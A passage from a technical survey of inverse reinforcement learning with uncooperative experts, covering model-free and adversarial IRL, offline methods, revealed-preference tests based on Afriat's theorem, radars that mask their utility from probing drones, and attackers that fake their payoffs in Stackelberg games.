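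Wei and colleagues also tested their algorithms on three simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D), with three datasets for each. Their algorithms beat the alternatives in six of the nine cases and came very close to the best in two more. In each case, the learner had only ten trajectories from the expert, plus a separate, more varied collection of transitions for the same body. Someone who owned the same model of robot as a rival might be able to produce such a collection, but an observer with only recordings of the rival could not. The scores measured how well the learner performed the task, which it can do well without having the right reward or beliefs.

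More recent work focuses on how certain the learner can be. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops statistical guarantees for quantities that depend on an inferred reward, such as how well the expert would do if the dynamics changed. These guarantees require the learner to control the errors in both its estimate of the expert's policy and the quantities it calculates from the transitions, so they are of little use to a learner with hardly any transition data.

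Behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, so *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions the agent might take under any of the models that remain possible. Suppose the defender in the two-target example knows only that attacks on X succeed at some rate p between 20% and 50%, and that the attacker knows the exact rate. The attacker's choices show that p × x = 0.6, so x, the value of a success on X, is between 1.2 and 3. If a new tool raised the success rate to 90%, the defender could predict only that the attacker would choose X between 52% and 85% of the time. If the tool instead doubled the success rate, an attempt on X would be worth 1.2, and the defender could predict without knowing p that the attacker would choose X about 55% of the time.

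## Do model-free methods remove the requirement?

Many popular IRL methods are model-free, and researchers often describe them as working with "unknown dynamics". Rawat and Rust explain that a model-free reinforcement learning algorithm uses raw transitions (s, a, s′) without estimating the transition probabilities T(s′|s,a).

Where a model-based method calculates an average over the possible next states, a model-free one averages over next states that actually occurred:

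Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V(s′) ≈ (1/n) [V(s′₁) + V(s′₂) + … + V(s′_n)]

Here s′₁ to s′_n are the states that result from taking action a in state s n times. T doesn't appear on the right-hand side, but some real or simulated machine has to produce these states, and they depend on that machine's dynamics. The learner can use them to learn about the expert only if the expert has the same dynamics.

Suppose the defender in the two-target example had never calculated a success rate and had instead fed its own staff's drill results into a model-free method. It would make the same mistake and infer that X is worth 0.67 instead of 2.

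### Reweighting sampled trajectories

Maximum entropy IRL normally uses T to predict the feature totals that it compares with the expert's. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the predicted totals from sampled trajectories instead. Their model gives a trajectory τ the probability:

P(τ) ∝ D(τ) U(τ) exp(w·f(τ))

The vector f(τ) holds the feature totals along the trajectory, and w holds the reward weights. U(τ) is the probability of the trajectory's actions under some baseline policy, such as choosing at random. D(τ) is the probability of the starting state multiplied by all the transition probabilities along the trajectory, so the dynamics enter the model only through this term.

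The learner then runs a policy π of its own choosing and records what happens. Each trajectory turns up with probability D(τ)π(τ), which differs from its probability under the model. To correct for this, the learner weights each trajectory by the ratio of the two:

D(τ) U(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / [D(τ) π(τ)] = U(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / π(τ)

D(τ) cancels only if the expert and the machine that ran π have the same dynamics, because the D(τ) in the numerator describes the expert's dynamics and the one in the denominator describes the machine's. If they are the same, the learner can calculate the weights without knowing any transition probabilities. Otherwise, each weight needs an extra factor, D_expert(τ)/D_learner(τ), which the learner can't calculate without knowing both dynamics.

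In the earlier example, the observed robot tries to drive to the door 60% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, so it gets there 54% of the time. The learner collects samples with its own robot, choosing at random between "forward" and "stop". If "forward" also works 90% of the time for the learner's robot, it reaches the door in 45% of the samples, and the method fits a weight of 0.36 on being at the door. If "forward" works only half the time, the learner's robot reaches the door in 25% of the samples, and the fitted weight rises to 1.26, making the door look more desirable only because the learner's robot has more trouble reaching it.

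In their experiments, Boularias and colleagues sampled from the expert's environment. In a simulated grid of 2,500 cells, their method learned a reward similar to the expert's from ten sampled trajectories. Maximum entropy IRL with a transition function estimated from samples missed the high reward at the goal because the estimate was poor. On a simulated racetrack, where maximum entropy IRL was given the possible next states and had to estimate only how often actions succeeded, both methods did nearly as well as the expert. Using samples directly therefore helped most when the learner would otherwise have relied on a poor model.

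Boularias and colleagues also recorded people playing ball-in-a-cup, in which a player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, their method learned a reward that led to a catch every time. The player's body didn't matter because the actions were accelerations of the cup, not movements of an arm, and the ball responds to the cup in the same way whoever holds it. A similar description of a rival's actions would help an observer, but a patrol robot's motor commands don't provide one.

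### Sampling on the learner's own machine

Random behaviour rarely resembles a skilled expert's, so most randomly sampled trajectories provide little information about the reward. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) improves the sampling policy while learning the reward, which it expresses as a cost (a reward with its sign reversed). The learner runs its current policy, uses the recorded trajectories to update the cost, adjusts the policy to do better under the new cost, and repeats. The transitions therefore come from the learner's machine. The method isn't entirely model-free, because it adjusts the policy by fitting simple local models of how the machine responds.

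Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to place a dish in a rack and pour almonds into a cup. A person gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm by hand. The expert and the learner therefore had the same arm, with the same weight, joints and motors. Guided cost learning placed the dish correctly every time and succeeded in 84.7% of pouring attempts. Relative entropy IRL never placed the dish correctly and succeeded in 10% of pouring attempts.

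The PR2 is a favourable case because the expert demonstrated the task by physically guiding the learner's own body. An intruder can't get this kind of demonstration, since it would need a rival to steer the intruder's robot round the corridor.

The learned costs were also less reliable than the behaviour. When Finn and colleagues reused the pouring cost to train a new controller for different cup positions, success fell to 34%. They explain that the cost tends to fit the demonstrations only locally, and suggest that a learner can keep the controller and discard the cost. That is reasonable when the goal is to perform the task, but an observer trying to find out what a rival wants needs the cost.

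### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weighted average with a classifier, the discriminator, that estimates whether each step came from the expert or the learner. In each round, the learner runs its policy and records its own transitions, as in guided cost learning. It then trains the discriminator on these transitions and the expert's recordings, and improves the policy so that its steps look more like the expert's.

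The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as:

exp f(s,a,s′) / [exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)]

Here π is the learner's current policy and f is a function the discriminator learns. If f depends only on the state and action, it ends up equal to log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. As explained earlier, this reward can't predict behaviour in a changed environment.

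Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a shaping term built from a second function, h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The shaping term accounts for the long-run value of where a step leads, so g doesn't have to. Suppose that turning left at a junction takes the patrol robot to its charger, which has a long-run value of 10, and turning right takes it to a storeroom with a value of 4. With γ = 0.9, a reward attached to actions may be 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4 higher for "left" than for "right", even if the robot's own reward is the same for both turns. If builders swap the two rooms, a robot that plans with this reward will still turn left and end up in the storeroom. With a reward attached to states, it would turn right, towards the charger.

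Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, under three conditions. Each action must have a deterministic outcome, the true reward must depend only on the state, and the environment must not allow ambiguities like the one between odd and even cells described earlier. Rawat and Rust point out that the split between g and h is only approximate when outcomes are random. If rewards depend on actions, changes in g can offset changes in h, so the learner can't tell immediate rewards from expected future ones without further assumptions.

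Separating the reward from the dynamics can make a large practical difference. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated four-legged ant had to keep moving after two of its legs stopped working. Using the reward from adversarial IRL, it learned a new way to crawl. A related method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), failed completely because it learns to copy the expert's behavior rather than a reward that can be reused with a different body.

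However, the researchers disabled the legs *after* the learner had inferred the reward. The guarantee covers a change of this kind, but not a difference between the expert's body and the learner's while the learner is still inferring the reward. In that case, the discriminator can distinguish them by how their actions turn out. If both visit each state equally often and nothing restricts f, it ends up as:

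f(s,a,s′) = log π_E(a|s) + log [T_E(s′|s,a) / T_L(s′|s,a)]

The last term compares the expert's dynamics, T_E, with the learner's, T_L, and is zero when they match. If "forward" works 90% of the time for the expert and 50% for the learner, the term adds log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to f when a move succeeds and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 when one fails. The learner would mistake the effect of the expert's better motor for part of the expert's reward. The dynamics-mismatch bound discussed earlier limits the learner's loss in performance here, but not the error in its inferred reward.

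Adversarial IRL can work well with indifferent experts when anyone can reproduce their transitions. Rawat and Rust describe its successful use on taxi routes in Shanghai, which they attribute to the fact that a given turn in the road network always leads to the same road. The goal was also to match the drivers' routes, not to predict what they would do if the roads changed.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

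Under the soft choice rule, Q determines the expert's policy and, with the right transitions, the reward:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

*IQ-Learn* (2021) proves that, for any fixed policy, there is a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and Q-functions. The learner can therefore search for Q alone instead of alternating between a reward and a policy. To convert Q into a reward, it replaces the sum over T with recorded next states.

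Those next states can come from recordings of the expert, which makes this approach more promising when the expert does not cooperate. If the defender uses the attacker's logged successes and failures instead of the drill results, it correctly infers that X is worth 2.

The recordings still have to show which action the expert took and what followed, and they must all come from one set of dynamics. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) warns that Q depends on the dynamics, so methods of this kind may not give consistent estimates from recordings that mix different dynamics. The paper's example is a fleet of cars with different wheel friction, and the same problem could arise if an observer pooled recordings of a rival's five patrol robots with different amounts of wear. The paper reports that methods which learn a reward first have repeatedly coped with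 this problem, although the observer would still have to plan with each robot's own dynamics to predict what it will do.

Ren and colleagues train the learner on a mixture of its own transitions and the expert's, which steers it towards useful states and reduces exploration. If the learner and expert have different bodies, this mixture has the same problem.

Even perfect recordings of the expert's transitions don't reveal its beliefs. Rawat and Rust stress that model-free IRL implicitly assumes rational expectations, so it would attribute the Lunar Lander players' misunderstanding of the controls to their goals.

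### Exploring the dynamics while consulting the expert

The learner can also explore an environment it doesn't know. In an example from *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a learner has to choose between four paths to different objects. An expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may prefer the carrot, or it may prefer the treasure at the end of another path but know that the treasure is very hard to reach. The learner has to find out what the paths are like to tell which explanation is right.

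The paper's algorithm tracks how uncertain the reward is for each state and action, accounting for errors in estimating both the expert's policy and the transitions. In each round, it plans a route that should reduce the uncertainty that matters most for choosing a good policy. The learner follows the route, recording where its actions lead and what the expert would do in each state it visits.

The number of samples this requires is at most of the order of:

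H⁵ R_max² |S||A| / ε²

H is the number of steps in an episode, R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε is the acceptable loss in value. The expression omits constants and logarithmic factors. It gives 160 million for the corridor with 400 states and four actions, ten-step episodes, rewards of up to 1 and an acceptable loss of 1. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the figure by 32, and halving the acceptable loss multiplies it by four.

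This is a worst-case limit, and the paper proves a lower one for problems where the best action is clearly better than the rest. The general limit is of the same order as the one for a learner that can sample any action in any state without having to travel there. In practice, having to travel can require many more samples. In simulations of the four paths, the algorithm needed about 10,800 samples to reach a set standard, compared with 17,800 for random exploration and only 1,900 for a learner that could sample anywhere.

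All these figures assume that the expert reveals what it would do in any state the learner visits. An intruder that only watches a patrol robot can't ask which way it would turn in a side corridor, so it learns the robot's choices only along the patrol route, however thoroughly it explores the rest of the building. The theory also uses the same transition function for the expert and the learner. This is natural in the four-paths example, where the expert gives advice about paths the learner will walk, but much less natural when the expert is a rival with a worn wheel.

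### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

Offline methods use only existing data, so the learner never has to experiment. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list five IRL methods in their survey of imitation learning. The one from 2016 trains by interacting with the environment, while the four from 2022 to 2024 train offline. Two of the four use video or sequences of states, without the expert's actions. This matters because, as the survey notes, an expert may be unable or unwilling to reveal its actions.

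Offline learning depends on coverage, meaning how well the recordings represent the states and actions the learner needs to know about. One common measure is:

C = max_{s,a} d_π(s,a) / d_data(s,a)

Here d_π(s,a) is the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, and d_data(s,a) is the share of recorded steps in which the robot does so. Suppose the robot turns into a side corridor once in every 1,000 recorded steps, and the observer wants to evaluate a policy that does so once in every ten. The ratio is 100, which means very little of the observer's data is relevant. If the robot never makes the turn, the ratio is infinite, and more recordings of the same patrol won't reduce it.

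Rawat and Rust report that methods such as GAIL and *IQ-Learn* leave Q undetermined for states and actions that the expert doesn't visit. They describe a more recent method, GLADIUS, that addresses this by assuming the learner already knows the reward for one action in every state. This assumption is sometimes plausible, as in a study of people reading serialised fiction, where the researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero. It is harder to justify for a patrol robot, which may stop to guard something or to save its battery.

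Avoiding an explicit model can also reduce statistical efficiency. Rawat and Rust describe another model-free estimator that is less efficient than model-based ones when the transition function has a known, simple form. Its developers expect it to do better as the transition function becomes more complicated. An observer who has a good floor plan but doesn't know a few success rates may therefore be better off estimating those rates.

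Institutions that supply offline data are often very cooperative. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) learns from records of hospital patients and of students using a tutoring program, because experimenting on them could be unsafe or impractical. In a classroom trial, a tutoring policy learned offline led to better test results than a baseline designed by experts. The tutoring program logs each decision and its result, but a rival has no reason to keep such a log for the observer. The trial measured how well the policy taught, which is weak evidence about whether the inferred rewards were the students' own.

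Rawat and Rust conclude that predicting behaviour under changed dynamics still requires a model, so an observer that infers the reward without estimating T may need to estimate it later.

### Expert–learner games in control theory

In 2023, the control engineers Wenqian Xue and colleagues published a related algorithm for machines that move continuously, in a setting they call expert–learner zero-sum games. The learner observes an expert's states and controls, such as its position and steering, and tries to reconstruct the cost that the expert minimises. Meanwhile, a disturbance pushes the learner's machine off course. The algorithm needs measurements of states and controls, but no model of either machine.

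Measurements can replace the model because they already reflect the dynamics of the machine being measured. Suppose an expert robot's distance x from the centre line of a corridor changes at the rate x + bu, where u is the steering effort and b is how strongly the robot responds. The robot steers by the rule u = −3x, which minimises the total over time of qx² + u², where q is the weight on staying near the centre line. Standard control theory gives q = 9 − 6/b, so q = 3 if the expert has b = 1. An observer that instead used measurements of its own robot, with b = 2, would infer q = 6 from the same steering rule.

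The opponent in this algorithm's zero-sum game is the disturbance acting on the learner, not a hostile expert. The expert pursues its own goal and does not try to mislead anyone. In the corridor, this would be like someone shoving the observer's robot while the patrol carries on as usual.

The table compares the access that each method requires. All of them also assume that the expert's beliefs about its dynamics are correct.

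| Method | Source of the transitions | Access to the expert | Condition on the dynamics or data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative entropy IRL | Any policy the learner runs | Feature totals from its trajectories | Learner and expert share the same dynamics |
| Guided cost learning | Repeated runs of the learner's machine | Demonstrated trajectories | Learner and expert share the same dynamics |
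| Adversarial IRL | Repeated runs of the learner's machine | Recorded states and actions | Shared dynamics during learning; a state-only reward if the dynamics change later |
| Inverse soft Q-learning | The expert's recordings, the learner's machine or both | Recorded states, actions and next states | All the data come from one set of dynamics |
| Active exploration | The learner's own exploration | Its action in every state the learner visits | Learner and expert share the same dynamics |
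| Offline IRL | A fixed set of recordings | Usually recorded states, actions and next states | The recordings cover the relevant states and actions |
| Expert–learner zero-sum control | Measurements of the machines | Measured states and controls | The measurements reflect the expert's dynamics |

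## Can the learner probe the expert instead of modelling it?

Even a model-free learner needs transitions from a machine with the expert's dynamics. An observer that can change the expert's circumstances can instead try to infer what the expert wants from how its behavior changes. Economists infer what shoppers want by watching how their purchases change with prices. They don't need a transition function because the prices show what else each shopper could have bought.

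Economists call this approach revealed preference, and it dates to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to uncooperative machines, such as an adversary's radar. The learner sends probes, each of which changes the resources that the expert's options require, and records how the expert responds.

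### Afriat's theorem

In round k, the probe α_k is a list of positive prices and the response β_k is a list of amounts, one for each price. The total cost α_k·β is the sum of each price times the matching amount. If the budget is 1, the expert can choose any β that costs no more than 1. The expert is a utility maximiser if one function U explains all its responses:

β_k maximises U(β) subject to α_k·β ≤ 1, for every round k

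U serves the same purpose as the reward elsewhere in IRL. The learner assumes only that U rises whenever one of the amounts rises, so the expert always spends its whole budget.

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat published an exact test of whether such a function exists. For any finite number of rounds, these three statements are equivalent:

- Some increasing utility function explains every response.
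- There are numbers φ_k and λ_k, with λ_k > 0, such that φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k α_k·(β_s − β_k) for every pair of rounds k and s.
- The responses satisfy a consistency condition called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

In these inequalities, φ_k is the utility of the response in round k, and λ_k is the value of a little extra budget in that round. If the expert would have gained a lot from choosing β_s instead of β_k, then β_s must have exceeded the budget in round k.

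GARP expresses the same idea without the unknown numbers. If the expert chose β₁ when β₂ was also within budget, it must like β₁ at least as much as β₂. The axiom rules out chains of such comparisons that return to their starting point, unless every response in the chain would have used exactly the full budget when the expert passed it over.

If the inequalities have a solution, the learner can use it to construct a utility function:

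Û(β) = min over k of [ φ_k + λ_k α_k·(β − β_k) ]

A linear program can find a solution or show that none exists. With 50 rounds, it has 100 unknowns and about 2,500 inequalities.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the probes are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so the first option is expensive in one round and cheap in the other. The expert responds with (0.2, 1.6) and then (1.6, 0.2). Each response costs exactly 1 at the time. At the prices of the other round, each would have cost 1.7, so the expert could never have afforded both. Its responses can't contradict each other, and Afriat's inequalities become:

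φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ 0.7λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ 0.7λ₂

One solution sets all four numbers to 1. Writing x and y for the two amounts, the reconstructed utility is then:

Û(x, y) = min(x + 0.5y, 0.5x + y)

Setting φ₂ to 1.6 instead also works, and so does setting φ₁ to 1.6. The expert may therefore like the responses equally or prefer either one. A smooth function such as x^(2/3) + y^(2/3) also produces exactly these responses. The learner gets a set of candidate utilities, and each candidate is ordinal, so it ranks responses without measuring how much better one is than another. Doubling or cubing Û would not change the expert's choices.

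Now suppose the expert responds to the same probes with (0.8, 0.4) and then (0.4, 0.8). Each response again costs 1 when the expert chooses it, but it would have cost only 0.8 in the other round. In the first round, the expert could have bought the second response and had 0.2 left over for more of either option, so it must strictly prefer the first response. By the same reasoning, the second round shows that it strictly prefers the second response. The inequalities confirm the contradiction:

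φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −0.2λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −0.2λ₂

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λ's are positive. No increasing utility function explains this expert.

A single careless choice can cause such a failure, so economists also measure how serious it is. One measure, the Afriat index, is found by shrinking every budget by the same factor until the contradiction disappears. Here the index is 0.8, as if the expert wasted up to a fifth of its budget.

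The test can reveal something only if the learner changes the probes so that some options become cheaper and others more expensive. If the second probe were (2, 1), every price would be double that of the first round. The expert could never afford its first response in the second round, so no pair of responses could fail the test.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee useful predictions. To predict the response to a new probe, the learner keeps every response consistent with the earlier ones. After the consistent pair above, it could predict that the first amount in the response to a probe of (1.2, 0.4) will be below 0.5, although the budget permits up to 0.83. For a probe of (0.75, 0.75), it could not rule out any response that used the whole budget.

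### A drone that probes a radar

Krishnamurthy's main application is a drone whose operator wants to know what the radar tracking it is optimizing. A cognitive radar adapts its signals to what it observes, for example by changing the shape of its pulses or the direction of its beam. If the operator knew the radar's utility function, they could predict these changes and jam the radar more effectively.

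The drone's manoeuvres are the probes. The radar estimates the drone's position and velocity with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a model of how the drone moves. Each element of α_k describes how unpredictably the drone accelerates in one component of its motion, and each element of β_k describes how precisely the radar measures one component. The radar can choose more precise measurements, but these use more resources or make the radar easier to detect.

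For the budget, Krishnamurthy assumes an upper limit on the precision of the radar's long-run estimate of the drone's state. He shows that this limit is equivalent to α_k·β ≤ 1, so Afriat's theorem applies.

In another version, several drones probe a radar, and its response is the share of time it spends watching each one. The radar has to keep the average precision with which it can already predict the drones' states, weighted by these shares, below a limit. A drone that manoeuvres more is harder to predict, so time spent on it adds less to the average, which encourages the radar to watch it. Each drone carries a detector that estimates how long the radar's beam is on it.

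The radar has to respond to the drone's manoeuvres to track it well, so the drone can probe the radar without its deliberate cooperation. Few observers can rely on the expert to respond to them in this way.

### What the learner needs to know instead

The setup still contains dynamics, but they mostly belong to the learner. The drone knows its own manoeuvres because it chooses them. The radar's tracker works much faster than the drone changes its probes, so the tracker's uncertainty settles to a steady level by the end of each round. This reduces the radar's many small tracking steps to one choice under one budget.

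In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) say they avoided using an MDP because IRL would then require complete knowledge of how the probes evolve from one step to the next. In their setup, the adversary sends a batch of probes and the radar returns a batch of responses, so the test doesn't depend on those transitions.

The learner needs to know the prices instead of T. In the inconsistent example above, suppose the expert's real costs were (0.5, 1.5) and then (1.5, 0.5). Each response would still cost 1 in its own round, but would have cost 1.4 in the other. The expert would then be consistent, and a learner with the wrong prices would wrongly conclude that it was irrational. Wrong prices can also make an inconsistent expert look consistent, or lead the learner to accept the wrong utilities.

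The learner must also know the form of the constraint. Krishnamurthy describes a generalisation in which the budget can be any known, continuous function that increases with the response, not just a linear one, and several limits can apply at once. A drone that knows its own manoeuvres exactly may still be wrong about what limits the radar, and it may not be able to detect the mistake from the responses alone.

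Finally, each round has to be a separate decision governed by the same utility. A radar that saves power for the next round breaks this assumption, as does a patrol robot that drives slowly today to preserve its battery for tomorrow. Much of IRL deals with this kind of planning ahead. Revealed preference therefore avoids the transition function partly because it only covers problems where the expert's present choice doesn't affect its future options.

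When the learner's measurements of the responses are noisy, even a rational expert may appear to violate the inequalities. Krishnamurthy therefore calculates the smallest relaxation that makes the inequalities solvable, and compares it with the relaxation that noise alone might require. If noise would rarely require that much, the learner concludes that the expert isn't maximising a utility. The learner can limit the chance of wrongly rejecting a utility maximiser to, say, 5%, but only if it knows the distribution of the noise. It can also adjust its probes to reduce the chance of accepting an expert that isn't maximising a utility.

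### Experts whose observations are hidden

An expert often acts on information the learner can't see. Krishnamurthy presents a test for this situation, based on a 2015 theorem by Caplin and Dean. The expert starts with prior beliefs about the state of the world, decides how carefully to look, receives a noisy observation, and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Looking more carefully takes more effort. The learner knows the true state and sees the action, but doesn't know what the expert observed or how accurate the expert's sensors are.

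The learner watches the expert in at least two environments where the rewards differ but the prior beliefs and the cost of looking are the same. It records how often the expert takes each action in each state. These frequencies must satisfy two sets of inequalities.

The "no improving action switches" condition requires that no other action has a higher expected reward than the one the expert takes, given how likely each state is when it takes that action. The "no improving attention cycles" condition requires that the expert can't do better in one environment, after subtracting the cost of looking, by looking as carefully as it did in another.

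Suppose a radar has to tell aircraft from decoys, and its opponent sends equal numbers of each. It is right 90% of the time in environment 1 and 60% of the time in environment 2. A correct answer is worth g₁ in the first environment and g₂ in the second, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. The radar passes the action condition, because its answer is always more likely to be right than wrong. If looking costs z₁ and z₂, the attention condition requires:

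0.9g₁ − z₁ ≥ 0.6g₁ − z₂ and 0.6g₂ − z₂ ≥ 0.9g₂ − z₁

Together, these give 0.3g₂ ≤ z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0.3g₁. The opponent can infer that a correct answer is worth at least as much to the radar in environment 1 as in environment 2, without knowing anything about the radar's sensors. If the opponent has other evidence that a correct answer was worth more in environment 2, it can conclude that this model doesn't describe the radar.

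The two conditions are necessary and sufficient for this kind of expert, but a learner that knows neither the rewards nor the cost of looking can always satisfy them by assuming that the expert is indifferent to everything and that looking has zero cost. Krishnamurthy suggests excluding this solution by requiring the inequalities to hold by some minimum margin. The theorem also assumes that the learner has watched infinitely many independent trials in each environment, so in practice the test needs an allowance for sampling error.

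The same method works when an expert collects observations one at a time until it is ready to decide. For cyber defence, Krishnamurthy suggests building a honeypot, a decoy system meant to occupy an attacker while the defender studies the attacker's behaviour. The defender would still need to know the relevant facts about the system, observe the attacker's final choices, and create environments that change the attacker's rewards without changing its observation cost.

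### How an expert can mask its utility

An expert that knows about the probes can change its responses. Pattanayak and colleagues show how a radar can give up a little performance to make its true utility a poor fit to the learner's data. In their method, the radar calculates its best responses, β*_k, and then looks for masked responses, β_k, that solve:

minimise Σ_k [ U(β*_k) − U(β_k) ]

subject to α_k·β_k ≤ 1 and M_masked ≤ (1 − η) M_original

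M is the margin by which the radar's true utility passes Afriat's test. The radar chooses η, which sets the amount of masking. At η = 0 it gives its best responses, and at η = 1 it removes the whole margin, which puts its true utility on the edge of the learner's set of candidate utilities.

In the earlier two-round example, suppose the radar's real utility is x^(2/3) + y^(2/3), so its best responses are (0.2, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.2). One way to measure the margin between rounds k and s is to use the utility's slope at β_k to predict the gain from moving to β_s, then subtract the actual gain. For the best responses, this margin is 0.80 in both directions. If the radar instead chooses (0.32, 1.36) and (1.36, 0.32), the margin falls to 0.39. The radar still spends its whole budget, and it loses as much utility as if its budget had shrunk by 1.3%.

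The masked responses still satisfy GARP, so the expert looks consistent to the learner. Suppose the learner has guessed that the utility has the form x^r + y^r and needs only the exponent. From the best responses it would correctly infer that r is 0.67, but from the masked ones it would infer 0.52. It would then expect the radar to spend 18% of its budget on the first component when facing a new probe of (1, 0.25), whereas the radar's true utility implies 6%.

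To remove the margin completely, the radar could choose (0.67, 0.67) in both rounds. The learner would then see no reaction to its probes. But this would be as bad for the radar as losing 16% of its budget, so the last part of the masking harms the radar much more than the first.

Pattanayak and colleagues simulated a radar with four components and 50 random probes. They tried two utilities, one that adds the square roots of the four amounts and one that adds their squares. In both cases, the radar's loss grew with η, and they conclude that a small loss is enough to largely mask its strategy. For the same η, the loss with the squared utility was about a tenth of that with the square-root utility. However, they measured each loss in the units of its own utility function, so this doesn't show in which case the radar gave up more in practical terms.

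*How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021), an earlier version of the work, measured the loss by how far the responses moved. With two components, the squared utility again required about a tenth as much change, this time compared with a utility that adds the amounts.

The 2022 paper also considers a learner with noisy measurements. In this case, the radar chooses responses that make the learner's statistical test more likely to reject the radar's true utility. In simulations, putting more weight on masking raised both the probability of rejection and the radar's loss. In the limit, the radar gave the same response to every probe. But the learner's test checks whether *any* utility fits the data, so even if the true one is rejected, the learner may correctly conclude that the radar is optimising some utility and only misidentify which one.

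Similar methods can hide the constraint. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), the adversary knows what the radar is maximising and wants to learn its budget. The adversary sends interference, and the radar chooses the signal that stands out best against it. To hide its budget, the radar deliberately exceeds or falls short of its usual limits. In a simulation with 100 rounds and six components, stronger masking required larger departures from those limits.

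Masking also requires the expert, here the radar, to know which method the learner is using. The radar needs the whole batch of probes before it answers the first one, because the optimisation chooses all the responses together. The optimisation may also find only a locally best solution.

The margin is an imperfect measure of how well the radar has hidden its utility. A utility near the edge of the candidate set fits badly by this measure, so a learner that picks a candidate near the middle will probably pick the wrong one. Masking does less harm to a learner that keeps the whole set and prepares for every candidate. Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the learner doesn't suspect any masking. A suspicious learner might treat the responses as approximate and consider a wider range of utilities, though its predictions would be vaguer.

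### Learning from an attacker's best responses

A defender can also probe an attacker by committing to a guard schedule and letting the attacker respond to it. In 2009, Letchford and colleagues studied how a defender can learn an attacker's payoffs from its best responses to such commitments.

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, X and Y, and an attack succeeds whenever its target is unguarded and fails otherwise. The guard is at X a fraction c of the time and at Y the rest. The attacker values X at 2 and Y at 1, knows c, and always makes the better choice. An attack on X is worth 2(1 − c) on average and an attack on Y is worth c, so the attacker chooses X when c is below two-thirds and Y when it is above.

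The defender can find this switching point, c, by halving the range that contains it with each schedule. It guards X half the time and sees an attack on X, then three-quarters of the time and sees an attack on Y, and so on. After ten schedules, it knows c to within a thousandth. If X is worth v times as much as Y, the attacker is indifferent when v(1 − c) = c, so v = c/(1 − c) = 2.

The last step uses the success rates, which are part of the transition function. If guards sometimes failed, the defender would need to know their failure rate to work out v. Even without that rate, it could see where the attacker switches, and the switching point may matter more than v for planning a guard schedule.

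Suppose the defender loses the same amount whichever target is hit. Its best schedule is to guard X just under two-thirds of the time. The attacker then attacks X and succeeds about a third of the time, gaining an average of 0.67 per attack. If the defender guarded X slightly more, the attacker would switch to Y and succeed two-thirds of the time.

The attacker can do better by pretending to have different values, a tactic that Gan and colleagues studied in 2019. If it behaves as though X were worth only 1.5, it switches to Y when c reaches 0.6. The defender concludes that it should guard X just under 60% of the time. The attacker then succeeds about 40% of the time at X and gains 0.8 per attack on average, instead of 0.67.

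To keep up the pretence, the attacker has to choose Y whenever the defender tests a schedule between 0.6 and 0.67, even though X would be slightly better. This lowers its payoff by at most 0.2 each time. In this example, it still collects more over the ten tests than an attacker that responds honestly, about 7.5 compared with 7.2, because the defender's search settles on schedules that leave X less well guarded.

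This attacker makes exactly the same choices as one that really values X at 1.5, so neither a consistency check nor more probes of the same kind can expose it. A defender that expects imitation has to account for the attacker's incentive to pretend when choosing its schedule, which makes the problem a game between the two.

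## What changes when the expert knows it is being watched?

An expert that pretends to have other preferences can gain far more than the attacker did in the guard-schedule example. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) studied this pretense in any game where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. They proved that, by faking its payoffs, the follower can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower can also compute its best fake payoffs efficiently.

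In one of their examples, a follower that responds honestly can earn 0.1 while the leader earns 0.9. By pretending to have different payoffs, the follower can raise its own earnings to about 1 and leave the leader with almost nothing.

A leader that expects deception can plan for it. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the leader announces a menu with one strategy for each follower type it might infer, and the follower then chooses which type to imitate. The leader designs the menu anticipating that choice, which makes inference part of the game. To do this, the leader needs a finite list of types and a probability for each.

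### Inferring rewards from an equilibrium

Most IRL research on games studies a simpler setting, multi-agent IRL, which infers the rewards of several agents that respond to one another. Because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, these methods replace the assumption of optimal behaviour with that of an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

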